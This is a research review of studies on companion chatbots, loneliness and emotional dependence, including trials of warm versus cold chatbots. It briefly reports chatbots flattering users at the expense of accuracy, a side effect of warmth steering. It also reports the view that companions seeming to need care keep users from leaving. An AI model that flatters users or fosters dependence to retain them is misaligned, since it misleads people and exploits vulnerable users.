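Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, asked 361 American chatbot users, aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54, whether chatbots were easier to deal with than people. Lonelier respondents were slightly more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was statistically significant only in the younger group, but the difference between the age groups could be due to chance. Lonelier respondents did not, however, find chatbots more comforting. They may choose a chatbot because it is easier than calling someone, without getting more from it than other people do.

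### Worry about being abandoned

Attachment anxiety is a persistent worry that the people one is close to will leave or don't really care. It differs from loneliness, since someone with a devoted partner and many friends can still feel it strongly. Anxiously attached people want frequent reassurance, which a companion chatbot can supply at any hour. The worry may come back when they lose access, which gives them a reason to return.

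Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, studied 504 Chinese users with an average age of 22.5. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.48) and a stronger emotional attachment to the chatbot (0.50). In their statistical model, emotional attachment accounted for about 39% of the link between anxiety and problematic use. The direct link between anxiety and problematic use was present among people who strongly anthropomorphised AI but practically absent among those who did so little.

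These results fit the theory, but emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, which is high enough that the two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing. If so, one can't explain much of the other. The results also come from a single survey, and according to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026), such studies don't show whether the insecurity came before the chatbot use.

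Still, attachment anxiety looks more promising than loneliness as an explanation of who gets attached. Bartz and colleagues found that it predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, wanting company mattered but loneliness did not. Both findings suggest that wanting closeness matters more than lacking it.

### More use, a stronger bond or more harm?

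The evidence that lonely people use companions more is weak. Greenwood and Shang found no link between loneliness and how often people used chatbots, and Liu and colleagues found almost none. Both surveys left out people who never use chatbots, so they can't show whether loneliness makes people start. There is better evidence that lonely people use chatbots differently. Liu and colleagues' three lonely groups tended to seek companionship or emotional support, and the narrative synthesis cites separate research linking loneliness to using chatbots for companionship.

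To find out whether lonely people bond more strongly with a chatbot at the same level of use, researchers have to hold use roughly equal. Guingrich and Graziano gave everyone the same daily task, and lonelier participants did not see Replika as more humanlike. But seeing a chatbot as humanlike is not the same as being attached to it. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, measured the bond more directly in 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially, most of them using general-purpose assistants. After adjusting for weekly hours of use, the most bonded group, about 30 people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.05 for the least bonded group.

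The bond may have relieved users' loneliness, or people who connect easily with others may also connect easily with chatbots. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that the loneliest people form the strongest bonds. Even the most bonded users were, on average, undecided about whether their AI could feel anything (3.94 out of 7), which fits Chen and colleagues' interviews.

The claim that the same bond harms lonely people more has been tested the least. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to testing it with a survey of 666 Chinese adults. The survey measured how dependent users were on an AI companion and how satisfying their chats were, meaning how far the chats made them feel free, connected and capable. Users with more satisfying chats were more dependent, and this link was stronger among lonelier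 people (0.41) than among less lonely ones (0.23). But loneliness made no significant difference to this link among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. The effect was much larger among the 83 users of other platforms. The questionnaires also overlapped, because one of the statements used to measure dependence, that the companion "really understands me as a person", might equally describe a satisfying chat.

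Guingrich and Graziano also compared the 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable (lonelier, with lower self-esteem and more mental health problems) with the other 47. The vulnerable users did not report larger effects on their relationships, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. But the Replika users were paid to try it, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may respond quite differently.

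## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Experiments lasting a few minutes or days generally find that companion chatbots make people feel less lonely. Longer studies often find no relief, and some link using chatbots for company to growing loneliness. The studies also differ in what they compared chatbots with and how they measured loneliness, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Nearly all of them were conducted on adults, so their results may not hold for younger teenagers.

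### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had adults spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with "Jessie", a companion chatbot the researchers built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and instructed to be interesting and very talkative. The others either chatted with Jessie believing it was a person, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone answered the three-question loneliness scale before and afterwards, based on how they felt at that moment. The table shows average scores on a 100-point scale, where higher means lonelier.

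| How participants spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and by 7.1 after talking to a person, so the researchers describe the two as on a par. Because the groups were small, however, the reported statistics are compatible with either one being better by about six points. There is also some doubt about whether the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. The fall after the chatbot was statistically significant and the fall after YouTube wasn't, but the 3.7-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

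The software matched participants with another online worker, whom they would probably never talk to again, so the human partner was not a close friend either.

People who chatted with the chatbot Jessie felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected. If that is typical, some people who would get relief from a chatbot may never try one.

### Feeling heard

The researchers' main explanation for the relief is "feeling heard", the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, which all ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. One was a caring companion, another was a formal assistant that avoided emotional responses, and the third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and help with grammar.

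Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who used the companion and by 2.1 among those who used the assistant, but did not change significantly among those who used the basic bot. Participants gave the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the basic bot. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage as how competent people found it, for example at keeping track of the conversation.

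Random assignment shows that the companion's instructions and presentation made a difference. It doesn't show that feeling heard was the reason, because participants rated the chatbot's listening and their own loneliness after the same conversation. Someone who felt more cheerful by then may have rated the chatbot a better listener and themselves less lonely. The assistant also labelled each message as AI-generated and displayed "Processing your request, please wait" where the companion displayed "Jessie is writing". ChatGPT is often much warmer than this assistant, so the experiment can't show that people get less relief from confiding in a general-purpose assistant than in a companion.

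Participants in any before-and-after study may guess from the first set of questions what the researchers hope to see. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat. The companion group still scored much lower on loneliness than the group with the basic bot (25.6 against 36.9). The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that distraction and talking about oneself are not enough to explain the effect.

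### The same relief every day

To study repeated use, the researchers had 314 people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while another 362 people only answered the loneliness questions each day. This version of Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations.

Across the week, average loneliness in the chatbot group was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The fall was largest on the first day and was about the same on each of the other six. People who had just talked to the chatbot were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days.

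These benefits did not seem to accumulate over the week. Loneliness fell by an estimated 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 points a day in the comparison group, which had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily questions caring. De Freitas now describes the relief as "acute rather than durable". The study can't show how many hours it lasts, because participants answered the questions straight after each chat and not again until the next day.

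According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's report on this research, the loneliest people benefited most. Some of that apparent benefit may be a statistical effect, because people who score unusually high on loneliness once tend to score closer to their average the next time, whatever they do in between.

### What users say about their own companions

People who choose to use a companion chatbot often say it helps. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of app-store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and 89% of the Replika reviews that did so were positive. But reviewers are self-selected, and people who felt worse and deleted the app may not have written a review.

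A survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, provides stronger testimony and is the source of the 3% figure for suicide prevention given earlier. De Freitas explains that, when asked open questions about Replika's effects, 30 students wrote that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These 30 were more likely than the others to be depressed. They raised the subject themselves, so a leading question can't explain their answers, and more students might have agreed if the researchers had asked directly.

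The answers are good evidence that some people valued Replika at a dangerous moment. They don't show that it prevented 30 deaths, because suicidal thoughts often pass and most people who have them do not kill themselves. The survey also could not include anyone who had stopped using Replika because it made them feel worse, or anyone who had died. To estimate the overall effect on suicide, researchers would need to compare users with similar students who didn't have the app.

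The same survey found that 90% of the students were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Because the students were surveyed only once, the results can't show whether the loneliness or the Replika use came first.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or another student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person participants might befriend. The researchers recruited 296 university students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and haven't yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day about their day.

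The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, to act like an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other groups. Chatting with Sam therefore reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day, although it did more to improve students' negative moods.

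Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the chatbot, Sam, showed more empathy than the human partners did. Students, however, showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. The study didn't test this, because the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give. De Freitas thinks companions that appear to need care are especially good at keeping users from leaving. If Li is right, such companions might also relieve loneliness better.

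De Freitas objects that the study's human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have given them a head start, and that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. In an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said that Sam had a built-in memory and could bring up details such as a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days before.

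The first objection is fair, but it only weakens the conclusion that *texting* a stranger reduces loneliness. It doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a one-line journal, which involved meeting nobody.

A fellow student can also offer things that no chatbot can, such as an invitation to a party. About a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of students with a human partner carried on, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those keeping a journal. In effect, the study compared a chatbot with the chance of a new friend on the same campus. That comparison is useful to a university deciding how to help its first-years, but less relevant to an 80-year-old who rarely leaves the house. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people.

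Petrova notes that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. That left less room for improvement, though the students who texted a peer did improve.

Other trials of similar length have given mixed results. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games and found no significant difference in loneliness. In the six-week trial that De Freitas cites and co-authored, students using a wellness companion became less lonely, but only in comparison with students who received nothing. People may feel better in any programme because they expect it to help or because someone is paying attention to them. Comparing a chatbot with journaling or word games partly accounts for this, unlike comparing it with nothing.

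### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Even a six-week trial is short compared with the years some people spend with a companion chatbot. Folk and Dunn (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and answered four surveys about their loneliness and their social use of chatbots, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

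A study that surveys the same people repeatedly is called a panel. It can help separate two explanations that look identical in a single survey, namely that lonely people turn to chatbots and that chatbots make people lonely. In their simplest form, such analyses estimate two equations:

- later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use
- later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

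Suppose Ana and Ben are equally lonely in January, but only Ana talks to a chatbot for company. If people like Ana tend to be lonelier than people like Ben by May, *b* is positive, which suggests that chatbot use increases loneliness. Suppose instead that two people use chatbots equally in January, but one is lonelier. If lonelier people tend to use chatbots more by May, *d* is positive, which suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots. Both can be true at once, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would each increase the other.

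Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, greater use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any change, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

Dunn's explanation, as reported by the Association for Psychological Science, is that the broader measure is closer to a person's settled view of their social life. A few months of talking to a chatbot might leave someone feeling more alone without changing their view of whether they have friends. Also, if people's answers to a measure barely change from one survey to the next, there is little change for chatbot use or any other factor to predict.

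Alternatively, the single-question result may be a fluke. Folk and Dunn's analyses were exploratory, meaning that they hadn't committed in advance to one particular test, and researchers who try several measures are more likely to find a link by chance. Folk and Dunn warn against drawing strong conclusions.

A panel also can't rule out events that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. If Ana's boyfriend leaves in January, she might start talking to a chatbot that week and feel lonelier in May because of the break-up. De Freitas objects that the panel had no non-AI control, a weakness it shares with a four-week trial discussed in the next section. Without such a control, it's hard to know whether people who spent more time on another solitary pastime would also have become lonelier.

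### Character.AI users with few friends

In August 2026 Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* publicised a study of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It is a single survey, supplemented by chat logs from some participants. Its main outcome was a six-question well-being score with only one question about loneliness, so the evidence does not fully support the headline.

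The minority of participants who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than other users with similar overall levels of use. The researchers found the same pattern when they identified companionship use from participants' descriptions of the relationship and when they identified it from chat logs. That consistency makes the link more believable, but it doesn't show that companionship use lowers well-being, because unhappy people may be more likely to look for company on Character.AI.

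Companionship users had especially low well-being if they spent more time with chatbots and were more involved with them, or if they confided in them more. Both results were less consistent, appearing when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots but not when they used the relationship descriptions.

The researchers measured social networks by asking participants how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. They were also more willing to confide in chatbots. This supports social compensation, described in the previous section, although the effect on companionship was small.

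Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship use and low well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's social network. Further tests suggested that any difference was too small to matter. If a chatbot could make up for missing friends, the link should have been weaker, or even reversed, among people with few friends, whereas it should have been stronger if such people were especially vulnerable.

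In Zhang and colleagues' regression, intense chatbot use was linked to *higher* well-being overall, and the link was stronger among people with small networks. The coefficient was about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average and about 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. This contradicts Stanford HAI's statement that intense use went with poor well-being among people with smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having many friends, but a single survey can't establish whether they are right. The intensity scale measured how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots as well as how long they used them, so a high score doesn't simply mean long hours.

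Everyone in the study had used Character.AI for over a month, and half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore leaves out people who tried it, felt worse and left, as well as people who felt better and no longer needed it.

### A year of Reddit posts

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared what 3,451 Reddit users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. These users had all written phrases such as "my Replika". The comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or in forums about films or cute animals.

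Replika users may differ from these people in many ways, so the researchers estimated everyone's propensity score, the probability, given their earlier posts, that they would turn out to be a Replika user. They compared only people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points.

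Software classified the posts. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points among Replika users, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about other people and their relationships, which may be a good sign.

The before-and-after figures for each group suggest that the relative increase in lonely language among Replika users arose because such language fell in all three comparison groups but hardly changed among Replika users. (Suicidal language did rise among Replika users.) Perhaps Replika kept people from getting over a lonely period as others did. But matching can create this pattern even if the chatbot has no effect. If Replika users were lonelier than most people on Reddit, the researchers had to match them with unusually lonely people from the other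 groups, some of whom may have had a bad year and then gone back to normal.

Timing also complicates the study by Yuan and colleagues. They searched for Replika users from January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play and users flooded the forums with distress. They also measured from each person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after the person started using the app. Someone might first post there because their chatbot's replies had suddenly become cold.

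The researchers also interviewed 18 adults who used companion chatbots. Many had started during periods of loneliness or remote work, or when they had no other support. If people often take up a companion while their lives are getting worse, they may post more about loneliness the following year even if the chatbot helps a little. Some interviewees said chatbots had given them more social confidence, but the researchers also heard about over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

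### Why the results differ

| Study | Period | Comparison | Measure | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Loneliness right now | Loneliness fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 1 week | Answering daily questions | Loneliness right now | Loneliness fell after each chat, without building up |
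| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a peer or a one-line journal | UCLA scale before and after | No better than the journal |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | People who used chatbots less | One question, and a broader measure | Loneliness rose on the single question only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single survey | Other Character.AI users | Six-question well-being score | Well-being was lower with companionship use |
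| Yuan and colleagues | 1 year before and after | Matched Reddit users | Language in posts | More lonely language relative to others |

The two sets of experiments can be reconciled because De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt straight after a chat, while Li and colleagues used the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the end of two weeks. A student could feel better every evening after talking to Sam and still have nobody to eat lunch with after two weeks. The improvement in negative mood that Li and colleagues found is probably the same kind of short-term relief.

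The choice of comparison matters almost as much. Doing nothing for 15 minutes raised loneliness by 4.9 points, so nearly any pleasant activity would compare well with it, whereas a chatbot would find it much harder to outperform a possible friend.

Nearly all the evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness comes from observational studies, in which people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. None of the randomised comparisons with a non-AI activity described here found that a companion made people lonelier. This is somewhat reassuring about the first few weeks of use. But the trials provide little evidence about harm that takes months to develop, or about people who seek out a companion and use it for hours a day, because the researchers chose the chatbot and usually set a short daily task.

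Short-term relief could cause long-term harm. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to seek company. Someone who feels better after half an hour with a chatbot may not bother to call a friend, and may have fewer friends a year later. This would explain why people can feel better after each chat but lonelier over time, though nobody has yet followed the whole sequence in the same people.

Chatbots can also bring people together. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used the AI for something unrelated. A lonely person might use the same chatbot to rehearse an apology to their sister or to avoid making one, and studies that measure only hours of use would not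 distinguish between the two.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns severely lonely people. Most of the students Li and colleagues studied were not severely lonely, and Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help such people or isolate them further. They might benefit most from a companion chatbot because they have so few alternatives, but they might also have the most to lose if it replaces the one friend they still see.

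## Does repeated use make people emotionally dependent?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. The best evidence that repeated use can make people more dependent comes from a trial in which British adults talked to an experimental chatbot for four weeks. Those with a warmer version felt sadder when the conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on 100-point scales. In another large trial, the people who chose to use ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, but ChatGPT may not have caused them. Both trials excluded minors.

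### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together. Someone who likes a café goes back, and stops going if the coffee gets worse. But a heavy smoker can crave cigarettes they barely enjoy.

If people want to use a chatbot more than they enjoy using it, that suggests dependence, because it rules out enjoyment, the most innocent explanation for repeated use. It doesn't prove dependence, since people also want to go to the gym without enjoying it much. Researchers therefore need to check whether using the chatbot does people any good.

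Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap in two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Setting the dose of warmth

The researchers wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it sought a relationship with the user. This relationship-seeking behaviour includes showing personality, simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself and signalling investment in the user. Written instructions are an unreliable way to control it, because users can talk a chatbot out of following them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

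Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

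The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one to the same message. A training algorithm adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. They applied it at only one intermediate layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. With strong steering, the same requests for a different style moved the chatbot by less than a quarter of a point.

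The trials set the dose, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it, and at 1 it was very warm and sociable. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, but not significantly less coherent. The researchers also scored 100 existing models, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so the warm half of the scale resembles products people already use.

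The vector that changed the chatbot's warmth also changed its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but people with the warmer versions probably also had a more agreeable chatbot, and either quality might explain why they bonded with it.

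### Twenty conversations or one

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five doses. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional topics and the other half to debate UK policy. Half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after every session and answered questions about attachment on Fridays.

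In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later. The researchers assigned doses at random within each trial, but they didn't randomly assign people to one session or 20. Comparing the two trials therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing doses within a trial.

### What a warmer chatbot changed

The table shows how much higher the average score was for people with the two warm doses than for people with the two cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

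| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Likeable, whole month | +5.4 |
| Engaging, session 20 | +4 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
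| Helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |

The warm chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4. About half of that was because people tired of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The rest was because people got used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by slightly more.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly through separation distress, asking how strongly people agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. The researchers say the final week drove this rise, because participants were about to lose daily access. This pattern looks more like sadness at a goodbye than a steadily growing craving. Some of the sadness may also have been regret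 that a paid study was ending, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed taking part.

In healthy relationships too, the excitement of a new partner fades while attachment grows, and nobody calls that dependence. Kirk and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a maturing relationship should also make people feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the AI over time (by 1.7 points a week), especially with warmer versions. This is a good reply, though four weeks of short, scheduled chats is little time for any relationship to mature.

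Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people find a chatbot off-putting when it gushes or claims to have lived a life. Drugs usually produce more dependence at higher doses, so the comparison with addiction fits poorly here. A company would not need an extreme design to get the strongest bond, and the median 2025 model was already fairly close to the peak.

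Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them, but its memory had no significant effect on most outcomes. Even without memory, warm chatbots scored about 13 points higher on seeming to remember participants, so warmth may create some of the same impression.

### How large is six points?

On the question about sadness, 0 meant "strongly disagree" and 100 meant "strongly agree". Average scores for separation distress, reliance and feeling understood were between about 42 and 50, so the typical participant did not quite agree that they felt sad. A 6-point difference would be hard to notice in any one person, though it could matter across millions of users.

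Differences between people were much larger. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or spend a few more minutes saying goodbye to their AI, without extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye scored 65.6 on separation distress, compared with 35.9 for the rest, a gap about five times the effect of a warm chatbot. People with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye overall, partly because many people with the coldest version also did, and 16% of those who did came away feeling more negative about it.

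People were also twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single one. A single session with a warm chatbot had no significant effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. These results suggest that repetition matters, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials.

### No better off, and no worse

Four weeks with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (mainly loneliness and social contact). The estimates were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.06, which rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. Participants felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, right after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. The experiments on loneliness also found relief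 after a chat but no lasting improvement.

Kirk and colleagues emphasise the lack of benefit because early dependence would look like wanting something more while gaining nothing from it. Their figures also show no average harm from warmth. But they compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

The topic of conversation also mattered. After a month, people who discussed their emotions had marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). They also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, about three times the effect of a warm chatbot. Part of the difference in reliance arises because the questions covered whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice, and people who debated policy had less advice to act on.

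### The "dependency" profile

Averages can hide a minority whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions, so the researchers estimated both trends for each participant. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress. Both trends rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which Kirk and colleagues describe as "signals of dependency formation".

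This result does not mean that 23% of users became dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count. The 23% also includes people who had the coldest chatbots. Kirk and colleagues note that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm. That is a much stricter test, and the dispute over the word "addiction" shows that it is difficult to apply.

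The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the profile, a difference of about four percentage points. The difference was about nine points, or one more person for every 11, between emotional conversations with a warm chatbot and political conversations with a cold one. This last figure is probably the most relevant to companion apps, which combine warmth with emotional conversation, although it still counts small changes.

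### People who could chat as much as they liked

Kirk and colleagues fixed the length and timing of the conversations, which made the doses comparable but meant that nobody could lose control of their use. That could more easily happen in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, where participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days but could use it as much as they wanted beyond that.

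The researchers recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic), making nine combinations. At the end they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effects of these assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Regardless of condition, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent.

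Some descriptions of this trial say that voice chats reduced loneliness and dependence. That claim comes from an earlier account of the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared voice with text after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the assigned condition may itself affect how long people chat. If an engaging voice leads fairly contented people to have long sessions, while only unhappy people have long sessions by text, then among people with equally long sessions the voice users would already be happier, and voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

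Differences between the trials may explain why Kirk and colleagues found effects on attachment while Fang and colleagues found none on dependence. The main comparison in the British trial had roughly 800 people on each side, against about 330 for each type of chat in the ChatGPT trial, which makes small effects easier to detect. The British trial also asked a single question about sadness, while the ChatGPT trial used a full dependence scale. And the ChatGPT conditions may not have differed as much as the researchers intended. Phang and colleagues found that replies in the text condition showed more emotional cues than replies in either voice condition, including the engaging one. Neither trial found that a more engaging chatbot made a clear difference to loneliness or well-being.

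### Why the heavy users' results aren't causal

Random assignment makes groups alike on average before the study starts, so a later difference between them must come from the assigned condition or from chance. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chat, but participants chose for themselves how many hours to spend chatting.

As in the year-long panel on loneliness, an outside event could therefore affect both use and outcomes. Someone who lost their job in the second week might chat more and finish the month lonelier. Adjusting for their loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for the job loss.

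Dependence could also cause heavier use, since someone who is becoming dependent will spend more time with the chatbot. This trial took its baseline dependence scores at the end of the first week, so anyone who took to the chatbot quickly already had a raised score when the researchers began to track change. In an interview for AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Fang said it was still unclear whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness.

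The trial also had no group without a chatbot, the weakness De Freitas pointed out. Phang and colleagues report that participants overall were both less lonely and less sociable after four weeks, but either change might have happened without the chatbot. Results can look quite different when there is a comparison activity. In the Replika trial, word games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

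To learn whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to randomly influence how much people use chatbots, for instance by offering a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users a reward for cutting down. If dependence then fell more in that half than in the other, use would be at least part of the cause.

Longer observation has the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because users interacted less with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing users, but such corrections depend on assumptions about who dropped out and why. Of those who did answer, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the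 idea that companions usually trap their users.

### A small share of users

Phang and colleagues also studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. They used software to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without humans reading them. They focused on "power users", who on at least one day were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation.

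Even among roughly 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed a given cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost completely, so it would be a poor guide to the experience of the people most at risk.

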